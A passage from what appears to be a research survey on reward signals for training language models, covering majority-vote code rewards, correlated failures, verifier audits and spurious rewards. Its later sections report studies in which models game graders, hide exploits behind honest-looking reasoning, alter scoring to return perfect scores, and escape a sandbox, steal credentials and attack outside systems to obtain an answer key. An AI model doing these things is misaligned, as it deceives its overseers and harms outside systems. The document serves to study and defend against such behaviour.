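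ERPO, the paper's own method, calculates the usual GRPO advantages, sets those of the top half of the group to zero and trains on the rest. In the interval example, the four buggy programs no longer get a positive advantage, the correct ones stay at zero, and the update pushes only against the spanning interval and the empty list. To prevent runaway randomness, ERPO adds a penalty of

$$\lambda \max(0,\ H - H_{\max})^2$$

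where H is the policy's average entropy per token and $H_{\max}$ is a fixed limit. Both λ and the limit were 0.5.

Three separate runs with the smaller model finished within about a point of one another in single-attempt accuracy (pass@1). The gains carried over to three other collections of contest problems, where average pass@1 rose from 13.8% to 25.4% without further training. With 256 attempts per LiveCodeBench problem, the trained 4-billion-parameter model solved 51.9% and the untrained one 40.1%, so training did more than make the model's usual answers more frequent.

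The reason the method works so well is less clear. Masking only the top 10% of each group gave a pass@1 of 29.8%, which supports the view that rewarding high scorers does harm. But masking 25% worked as well as masking 50%, even though the smaller mask can leave some high scorers with a positive advantage. ERPO also beat training on trusted public tests, which is surprising because those tests check actual correctness. However, the training on public tests used ordinary GRPO without the mask or the entropy limit, so the comparison can't show that agreement is the better signal.

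The mask doesn't always protect correct programs. If six of eight programs have the < bug and two are correct, the correct ones have the lowest scores and each gets an advantage of −1.73. The policy is also still rewarded for agreement, so it could collapse into writing programs that all print 0. Runs of 150 steps may be too short to reveal this.

### Selecting a program and training on the selection

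Other methods use agreement to select one program from many, and some then train the model on that program. If the selection is wrong, training on it affects later answers as well as the current one.

*Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares programs' behavior to select one of them, without training the model. Its method, DiffCodeGen, samples 18 programs, fuzzes one of them for a minute to collect inputs, and runs all 18 on those inputs. It measures the distance between two programs as the share of inputs on which they behave differently, and uses these distances to divide the programs into two clusters. It then returns the most central program of the larger cluster. On LiveCodeBench, this raised accuracy by 0.5 to 13.5 points, depending on the model and the version of the benchmark. GPT-4o mini improved from 40.9% to 54.4%, and GPT-5 nano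 from 88.5% to 91.2%.

Most of the benefit comes from the first few programs sampled. GPT-4.1 nano scored 47.4% with one program, 51.9% with four, 53.8% with eight and 54.4% with 18. The researchers acknowledge that the method may select a wrong program with confidence if most candidates share a misconception or if the description is ambiguous. The fuzzer adds a smaller risk. It looks for inputs that reach new parts of the one program it tests, so if that program lacks a special case that others handle, nothing guides the fuzzer towards inputs that trigger that case.

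Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, tested both selection and training. Their method, Functional Majority Voting, discards programs that fail to run on any of the inputs and gives each remaining program the score

$$S(c_i) = \sum_{j \ne i} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\{o_{ik} = o_{jk}\}$$

where $o_{ik}$ is the output of program i on input k. The score counts how often other programs return the same output, summed over all inputs, and the method selects the highest scorer. In the interval example, a program with the < bug scores 20 and a correct one 19. The Probe Consensus Reward asks only whether an output is the most common, so it would give the same scores if the touching probe had split seven to one.

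The method worked well for selection. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 30.8% of LiveCodeBench problems on a single attempt and 41.2% when selecting among 64 attempts by vote. For 48.9% of problems, at least one of the 64 attempts was correct. Launer and colleagues ran the programs on the benchmark's own test inputs, without the expected outputs. Those inputs probably expose faults better than inputs a small model would write. In the ERPO experiments, using CodeT to select among 32 programs with tests written by the model itself raised accuracy by only about three points. The models and selection rules also differ, so input quality may explain only part of the gap.

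Launer and colleagues then trained the same model, giving a reward of 1 to programs whose outputs all matched the consensus and 0 to the rest. They took the consensus either from the selected program or from the most common output on each input. They used 32 or 128 rollouts per problem.

| | Single attempt | Vote over 64 | At least one of 64 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.8% | 41.2% | 48.9% |
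| After training, four versions | 34.4% to 36.9% | 38.9% to 40.5% | 44.2% to 46.6% |

Single attempts became more accurate, but never as accurate as voting had been before training. Voting over the trained model's programs did slightly worse than voting over the original model's. The standard errors are around four points, so no single decline is conclusive, although all four versions declined on both measures. When the researchers trained on half of the benchmark, accuracy on the other half rose from 31.6% to about 34.4%, which is also within the margin of error.

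This differs from the mathematics results in *TTRL*, where the trained model became more accurate than its own initial vote. Launer and colleagues attribute the difference to shared wrong answers. Their model's wrong programs agreed with one another much more often than wrong answers in mathematics did, so more of them earned the reward.

A third approach trains the model to imitate selected programs. In *UCoder* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a model writes its own programming problems, about 100 tests for each, and then 128 programs per problem. The method discards programs that often fail to run, groups the rest by how they behave on the tests, and selects one program from the largest group. It fine-tunes the model on the selected programs and repeats the process for six rounds.

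Wu and colleagues give a theorem to justify this. If any two wrong programs return the same output on a test with probability at most p, then among n programs and |T| tests, the largest group contains only correct programs with probability at least

$$1 - \delta - n^2 p^{|T|}$$

where δ is the chance that too few programs are correct. With 128 programs, 100 tests and p = 0.5, the last term is practically zero. But the formula multiplies p by itself once for each test, as though every test gave two wrong programs a fresh chance to differ. Two programs with the < bug agree on every test, so for them p is 1 and the guarantee disappears.

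The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, improved most. Its accuracy rose from 72.0% to 85.2% on MBPP, the collection of short Python problems, and from 13.0% to 22.9% on LiveCodeBench. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the round that Wu and colleagues report as best raised MBPP from 86.2% to 89.7% but lowered LiveCodeBench from 22.1% to 21.4%. Consensus appears to be better than picking at random among programs that run. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 22.1% on LiveCodeBench when trained with consensus and 15.3% when trained on random picks, although random picks did slightly better on some other benchmarks. The round-by-round figures need some caution because the 7-billion-parameter model has identical scores on all ten measures in rounds 2 and 4, which looks like a reporting error.

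### Why separately written programs fail together

Engineers faced the same problem in the 1970s with *N-version programming*. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. If three versions each fail on 1% of inputs and their failures are independent, at least two of them fail on only about 0.03% of inputs.

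Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why failures can coincide even if the teams never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Averaged over all inputs,

$$P(\text{one version fails}) = E[\theta]$$

$$P(\text{two versions both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

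If versions failed independently, the probability that two fail together would be only the first term, $E[\theta]^2$. The second term is the variance of difficulty, so versions fail together more often than this unless every input is equally hard. A majority vote among three versions fails if at least two fail in the same way. When only one wrong output is possible, the probability of this is $E[3\theta^2 - 2\theta^3]$.

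The table compares four cases in which a single version always fails on 1% of inputs:

| Share of inputs that cause failures | Share of versions that each defeats | Two versions both fail | A vote of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 5% | 20% | 0.2% | 0.52% |
| 2% | 50% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 1.25% | 80% | 0.8% | 1.12% |

In the third row, half of all versions fail on each of 2% of inputs. Two versions then fail together on 0.5% of inputs, 50 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, and a vote of three fails as often as one version. In the last row, the vote fails more often than one version.

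Rollouts from one policy fit this model closely, because the policy samples each program separately and the programs are therefore independent given the policy and the task. Here θ(x) is the chance that a sampled program fails on input x. As with majority answers, if the sampled programs tend to give the same wrong output, drawing more samples doesn't correct the error.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment and its repetition

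John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass 200 tests, then ran on a million random inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if they failed independently, and a few mistakes in geometry caused most of the shared failures.

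*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification and 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On the million inputs, 27 of those 48 never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times. At least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

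Most of the shared failures came from one misunderstanding. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The points (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. The same mistake appeared in Python, Rust and Pascal programs and across several coding tools.

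Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, when Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups. But the worst program accounts for more than half of the single-program failures. Without it, the average for a single program is about 173, so voting helped a typical program much less than the drop from 387 suggests.

The shared mistake explains the second figure almost exactly. The results fit a pattern in which about 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. A random group of three contains at least two of those 18 about 31% of the time, and 31% of 419 is about 131. Voting in groups of three therefore removed nearly all the isolated failures but not the shared one. A vote among all 48 programs would have removed the shared failure too, because 30 got the circle right. If 30 had got it wrong, the larger vote would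 have failed on all 419 inputs.

### Mixing models and languages

Even if samples from one model share faults, programs from different models or in different languages might not share them. Two studies from July 2026 tested this. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) collected programs for 224 contest problems from twelve models, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. They kept only those that passed three basic tests. On average, 88% of the programs for a problem were fully correct, and voting raised this to 90% with three programs and 91% with five.

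They then divided each gain by the gain that independent failures would have produced:

| Groups of three programs | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| All from the same model | 27% |
| From different models | 44% |
| All in the same language | 37% |
| In different languages | 44% |
| All from the same style of prompt | 41% |
| From different styles of prompt | 44% |

Mixing models helped most, while varying the prompt made little difference. Even so, no combination beat the best single model. The strongest pair reached 97%, and one of the two, GPT-OSS, reached 98% alone. Failures also coincided more often on edge cases, such as inputs at the limits of the allowed range, where a verifier's accuracy matters most.

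Programs that fail on different inputs can still share the same underlying fault. For one problem about connections on a grid, 34 partly correct programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most of the programs relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored how the values were arranged. A method that groups programs by their outputs would treat these as many different mistakes. This is fairly harmless for a vote, because scattered wrong outputs rarely win, but it means that varied outputs are not evidence of varied reasoning.

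Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, were more optimistic, but they counted a pair of programs as failing only if both failed on the same input. A reward can't use such a pair directly, because when the two programs disagree, the verifier still has to determine which is right. The study covers three old contest problems, with programs from 14 models and human submissions written before language models were common.

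Pairs in different languages often did better than pairs in one language, especially when the languages were dissimilar, such as C++ and Java. Pairing a human-written program with a generated one often helped even more. On a problem about the divisors of factorials, for pools in which a single program fails on one input in 100,000 on average, the results were:

| Pair | How many times less often the pair fails than one program |
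|---|---|
| Two generated programs | 119 |
| Two human-written programs | 212 |
| One of each | 407 |
| Two programs with independent failures | 100,000 |

The mixed pair is the best of the three real pairs but is still far from independent. In a few comparisons on another problem, mixed pairs did better than independence predicts, which can happen when each kind of program tends to succeed where the other fails. Almeida and colleagues warn that figures for such reliable programs can depend on a single remaining fault.

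Their third problem shows how a group of models can share a mistake. It asks for the prime factors of a factorial in a particular output format. Generated programs failed more than 20% of the time on nearly all 99 tests, though most of the tests were only moderately hard for human-written programs. The researchers suspect that many models got the format wrong. If so, a majority reward would favor the wrong format on every input, and mixing these models would not have corrected it.

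For training, these results suggest adding programs from other models to the vote, because a policy's own rollouts all come from one model, and single-model voting had the smallest gains. But if one of the other models is clearly stronger than the policy, comparing each rollout with only that model's programs may be better than letting weaker models outvote it. The stronger model then serves as a pseudo-oracle, though any faults it shares with the policy still go undetected.

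## Measuring a reward and detecting when it is gamed

When programs or answers share a fault, comparing them with one another doesn't reveal it. To find out how often a reward is wrong, trainers need some trusted verdicts from outside the training loop. They can get them with an audit:

1. Sample outputs from the policy on tasks like those in training, and get a trusted verdict on each one. The verdict can come from an expert, or from a check that is too slow for training, such as hours of fuzzing.
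2. Run the verifier on the same outputs and estimate its false-positive and false-negative rates.
3. Search for cheap ways to earn the reward without doing the task.
4. Train, and save a random sample of rollouts along the way.
5. Repeat the first three steps on the newer rollouts at regular intervals, and whenever the reward jumps.

The audited outputs should come from the policy because a verifier may catch one kind of mistake and miss another. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated error rates on answers they had artificially corrupted, and a policy's own wrong answers may be harder to catch. The audit verdicts also have to stay out of the reward, or the policy may learn to exploit mistakes in the audit too.

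### How many outputs to check

Suppose the audit set contains 300 wrong outputs and the verifier rewards none of them. If the true false-positive rate were p, this would happen with probability $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%$$

so the trainer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of wrong outputs. If the verifier had rewarded three of the 300, the upper bound would be about 2.6%.

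This calculation assumes that the outputs are independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of mathematics checkers in which errors on eight rollouts for the same question had a correlation of 0.53. At that correlation, 300 outputs in groups of eight carry about as much information as 64 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to nearly 5%. Taking one output from each of 300 questions is better.

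Whether a 1% bound is low enough depends on how often the policy succeeds. Suppose the policy solves a task 2% of the time, and the verifier has a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 10%. Of 1,000 rollouts, the verifier rewards 18 of the 20 correct ones and 49 of the 980 wrong ones. Only 18 of the 67 rewards, or 27%, go to correct outputs, even though J is 0.85. The table repeats the calculation for lower false-positive rates and gives the audit size needed to establish each one as an upper bound.

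| False-positive rate | Share of rewards that go to correct outputs | Wrong outputs to check, if none passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27% | 59 |
| 1% | 65% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |

On hard tasks, then, a clean audit of 300 outputs still allows for a reward that is wrong a third of the time.

The false-negative rate is harder to estimate because correct outputs are rare. At a 2% solve rate, finding 300 correct outputs takes about 15,000 verdicts. Checking every rewarded output and only a sample of the rejected ones saves work, but here just 2 of the 933 rejected outputs are correct, so a sample of 100 would probably contain neither. If the trainer has a few known solutions, running them through the verifier is an easier way to check whether it rejects correct outputs.

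### Cheap ways to pass

A random sample can miss a rare exploit. If one output in 1,000 contains it, an audit of 300 outputs misses it about 74% of the time, and training may then make the exploit common. Trainers therefore have to look for exploits deliberately. They can start by scoring an empty output, a constant answer, a copy of the question and a program that exits early.

An audit of a checker should also include unusual reference answers. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, a mathematics checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or larger. A sample with only smaller reference answers would not expose this error.

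Model-based judges need the most thorough search for exploits. When the submitted answer was only a single symbol or a stock opening, the average false-positive rate was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. When researchers used a judge with this weakness as the reward, 94% of the policy's outputs became just "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty outputs, though testing the judge on an empty output before training would have taken seconds.

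### Error rates that change during training

An audit before training covers only the mistakes that the policy makes at that point. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of a verifier without reference answers. As the model that wrote the answers got stronger, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepted rose from 32% to 83%, presumably because they became more convincing. With a false-positive rate of 83%, J is at most 0.17. The verifier also rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

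That test compared different models rather than one policy during training, but there is some evidence from training too. In one majority-reward run by He and colleagues, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in roughly 260 steps. When a weak judge graded medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not actually meet rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend, and neither did the leaky test suites in Zhang's experiments. Error rates seem most likely to shift when the verifier is a language model or depends on the policy's own answers.

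Gaming can also return after it seems to have stopped, so a clean audit halfway through training does not rule it out later. In experiments where the policy could modify its own evaluator, early attempts failed and the policy stopped trying for a while, but later attempts succeeded. One small model ended up gaming 99.9% of its tasks and solving 1.2%.

### Warning signs and what they miss

The clearest warning sign of gaming is a reward that keeps rising while accuracy on audited outputs stalls. But small audits detect only large gaps. With 300 outputs and an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points for one audit and about 8 points for the difference between two separate audits. Using the same tasks in both audits makes the comparison more precise. A gap also doesn't always mean the policy is getting worse. Zhang's leaky tests, for example, inflated the training reward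 but did little harm.

**Falling pass@k** can reveal damage that single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) does not show. Suppose that before training, the policy solves one task in 60% of attempts and another in 10%, and that after training it always solves the first and never the second. Average pass@1 rises from 35% to 50%, but average pass@16 falls from 91% to 50%. When Zhu and Kang trained a model on its own wrong answers, its pass@k dropped below the untrained model's for every k above 1.

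A drop in pass@k is not proof of gaming, because training with correct rewards can also narrow the range of answers. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which the advantage of RLVR-trained models over their base models shrank or disappeared once both had the same number of attempts.

**Losses on single problems** can be hidden by an average. In a study of majority rewards that Gupta and Joshi cite, three models together lost 21.6% of the problems and gained only 0.7%, while pass@1 stayed flat or rose. Listing results by problem would show these losses, but each problem needs many samples. A policy that solves a problem 20% of the time will fail all of eight attempts about 17% of the time, so some problems will look lost by chance.

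Reading a policy's reasoning helps detect an exploit only if the reasoning mentions it. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained open models in coding environments with known flaws. When training included a penalty for drifting from the original model, some models learned to exploit the flaws while their written reasoning described honest work on the problem.

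Automatic detectors have mixed results. In one test on coding transcripts, a language model's detection score rose from 0.45 to 0.63 out of 1 when it compared ten transcripts at a time, but the score was at most 0.4 for exploits that depend on the meaning of the code. In another study, an auditing agent that did not see the judge flagged all six runs in which the policy had gamed a rubric. Researchers could also plant "canaries", easily exploitable problems that should reveal gaming early. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* raises the question of how well canaries work but has no results yet.

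### Random rewards that raised scores

Higher scores on a trusted benchmark are not enough to show that a reward works. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and changed only the reward. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The true answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's majority answer | 27.1 |
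| The majority answer, using only questions where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular: each rollout had a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A random reward carries no information about correctness (J = 0), yet it produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding true answers. Rewarding majority answers gained 27 points, only about 6 more than random rewards.

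The result did not hold for most other models. Llama and OLMo models barely improved or got worse with random or wrong rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than all the models, the rewards that did not use true answers changed the Qwen model's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues suggest that GRPO's limit on the size of updates is responsible. Once a token's probability reaches about 1.2 times its old value, GRPO stops pushing it up. A token at 50% can therefore gain 10 percentage points in one update, while a token at 1% can gain only 0.2. This difference would strengthen habits the model already has.

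One such habit is writing Python code as part of the reasoning, without running it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers, and it was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Starting every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the model's accuracy by 15 points without any training, but lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

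Rewarding any answer that contained "python" also helped the Qwen2.5-Math models, although the same word caused the worst collapse in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues. Their idea of conditional advantage may explain the difference. In mathematics, the Qwen2.5-Math models' answers with code were better than those without, so the flawed reward favoured better answers.

### Had the model seen the questions?

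A second explanation is *contamination*, meaning the benchmark's questions were in the model's training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each question and let them continue. The table shows how often they reproduced the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
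| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions. On a new set of randomly generated arithmetic problems, true rewards improved it steadily, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly made it worse. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards mainly help the model retrieve memorized answers. The comparison is imperfect because the long arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same contamination pattern in Qwen3-8B, but no memorization effect in Llama or OLMo models.

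Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject both explanations and argue that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training problems. In their runs, the limit on updates affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and removing it often improved results. They calculate that the limit's effect is at least 17 times smaller than the ordinary update. This size difference is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ordinary updates from random rewards average out to zero, while a small effect in a constant direction adds up.

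Gains also appeared outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable. But Chen and colleagues say that this model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, so the result doesn't rule out contamination as the cause.

Their mathematical model doesn't explain the gains either. If $n_c$ of G rollouts are correct, true rewards give the correct ones a total advantage, before GRPO's rescaling, of

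$$\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

and the expected loss from random rewards is exactly the same amount. On average nothing useful is left, however strong the model is.

These runs show that entropy is a poor warning sign. It fell with the limit on updates and rose without it, and accuracy improved in some runs under each condition.

The cause is still unsettled, and more than one explanation may be right. When judging other rewards, the contamination matters most. The largest gains in *TTRL* came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500, the three benchmarks that this model could partly reproduce from memory. Gupta and Joshi surveyed 46 studies that trained a policy and found that 44 of them used a Qwen model.

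### Crediting a reward with a gain

To show that a reward caused an improvement, trainers need to rule out simpler causes:

- **Any reward would have worked.** They can repeat the training with random rewards and with rewards for format alone, and credit the new reward only with the difference.
- **The model already had the ability.** The untrained model should get the best available prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a prompt with a few worked examples, which costs nothing to train. Wu and colleagues found that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain only brought it back to the accuracy it had without a chat template.
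- **The test conditions changed.** Both models need the same length limit, sampling settings and number of attempts. Tu and colleagues retested one 1.5-billion-parameter model under standard conditions and got an AIME 2024 score 7.87 points away from the published one. The exam has only 30 questions, so that is a difference of between two and three questions.
- **The result was luck.** Several training seeds are necessary, and the report should include the final checkpoint as well as the best one.
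- **The model had seen the questions.** The test should include problems newer than the model, and at least one other model family.

Trainers should also count unanswered questions, because a model can raise its score by guessing more. In a comparison by Tu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 factual questions unanswered, while a reasoning model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning left 103. On the questions both attempted, the reasoning model's accuracy was 10.0%, compared with 12.5% for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. A model trained only to imitate another model's reasoning showed nearly the same change, so reinforcement learning is not the only cause.

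### Attacking and repairing the verifier

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automated both finding and repairing flaws in verifiers. They first asked three frontier models to pass 1,968 computer tasks without solving them. The models saw the instructions but not the verifier's code, and they found a way to cheat on 323 tasks, or 16%.

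The repair method uses three agents in turn:

1. An attacker tries to pass without doing the task.
2. A fixer changes the verifier so that it rejects the successful attack.
3. A solver does the task honestly. If it no longer passes, the method discards the change.

This continues until the attacker fails three times in a row or the method has completed ten rounds. The solver is meant to prevent new false negatives. During hardening, the attacker can read the verifier's code, and fixers share repairs across tasks that use the same evaluation software.

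Gemini 3 Flash did the attacking and fixing. The researchers then tested the repaired verifiers against stronger models, which could not see the code:

| Benchmark | Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Publicly known exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench | New attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench | New attempts by Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 0% |
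| Terminal Bench | Publicly known exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench | New attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 17% |

The KernelBench tasks share one verifier, so a repair found on one task protects all the others. Terminal Bench tasks each have their own tests, and the method left most of the known exploits there working. On KernelBench, the fixer also blocked a legitimate way of loading code. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had used a single reference solution instead of a solver agent, and the reference didn't load code that way.

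They did not train a policy against the repaired verifiers, and training may find attacks that a few prompted attempts miss. Gupta and Joshi's experiment did include training. Fine-tuning a judge on known exploits cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses. A new search still found phrases that fooled the fine-tuned judges between 9% and 31% of the time, so the search must be repeated after each repair.

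### Misbehavior beyond the task

Gaming a reward can also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025, Anthropic published experiments on models that had learned to game some of its production coding environments. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarizes the results, reporting that the models went on to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious actors and try to sabotage safety research, although nobody had trained them to do so.

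According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, three measures worked in these experiments: preventing the gaming, varied safety training with human feedback, and *inoculation prompting*. Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that gaming is acceptable in this case. The model still games the reward, but the misbehavior doesn't spread. One likely reason is that the model doesn't learn to associate earning rewards with breaking rules.

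Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, easily produced gaming in open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, but wider misbehavior was inconsistent. When the prompt described the flaws, the most affected models misbehaved in 4.0% to 6.4% of tests overall. One model that had learned about the flaws from synthetic documents reached 12.8% overall, and 65% on a test where it could frame a colleague for misconduct.

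Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect when they trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. Models that learned to game the tests scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misbehavior. With inoculation prompting, they scored about the same as models that had never learned to game. But Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from such prompts.

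Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model before reinforcement learning, with about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented gaming as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke favorably of gaming, but its misbehavior scores after reinforcement learning were higher, between 0.37 and 0.55. The model's stated views therefore predicted poorly how later training would change it.

Inoculation can confine gaming to the training prompt. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models exploited a flaw almost 100% of the time with the inoculating sentence and hardly ever without it. But because the gaming depends on the prompt, it could return in another context, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide misbehavior that some contexts still trigger.

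In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained a larger model, the size of Claude Opus, on 80 production environments they knew to be exploitable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its isolated environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never did so. It appeared well behaved where there was no obvious grader, and the researchers found no self-preservation or sabotage of research. Ordinary behavior tests could therefore miss the problem.

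Models trained for release show milder signs of the same tendency. OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models explicitly reason about what their grader will reward. According to *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, cheating on tasks increased more during post-training than any other category of misbehavior, by 0.35 on the measure used. In two cases, the model altered a scoring system to always return perfect scores.

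Gaming can also pass from one model to another. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models first learned from another model's outputs, 1.2% of which contained gaming. Two of the six began gaming within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Selecting the outputs by true reward instead of the flawed reward removed the problem. For large training runs, Qi and colleagues recommend searching environments for exploits, monitoring transcripts, and using inoculation prompting to limit the harm from any remaining gaming.
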